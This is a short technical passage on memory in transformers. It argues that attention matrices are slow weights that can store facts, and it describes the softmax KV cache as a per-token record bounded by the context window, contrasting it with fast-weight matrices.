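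The attention matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are slow weights, as the MLP weights are, so it is misleading to assign the fast memory to attention and the slow one to the MLPs. These matrices determine what a model writes to the fast memory from its prompt and what it can retrieve, and they can also store facts themselves. The two-layer transformer of Singh and colleagues had no MLPs, so its attention layers had to store the label for each of 12,800 character classes.

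The cache in a softmax transformer is more like a record than a weight matrix. It keeps a separate key and value for every token until the text exceeds the context window. Irie and Gershman note that everything outside the window is then lost, whereas a fast-weight matrix has no fixed limit and can retain a trace of much older text. Although each token has its own entry in the cache, Chlon and Huang point out that later entries contain information from earlier ones, so removing a passage means recomputing everything after it.
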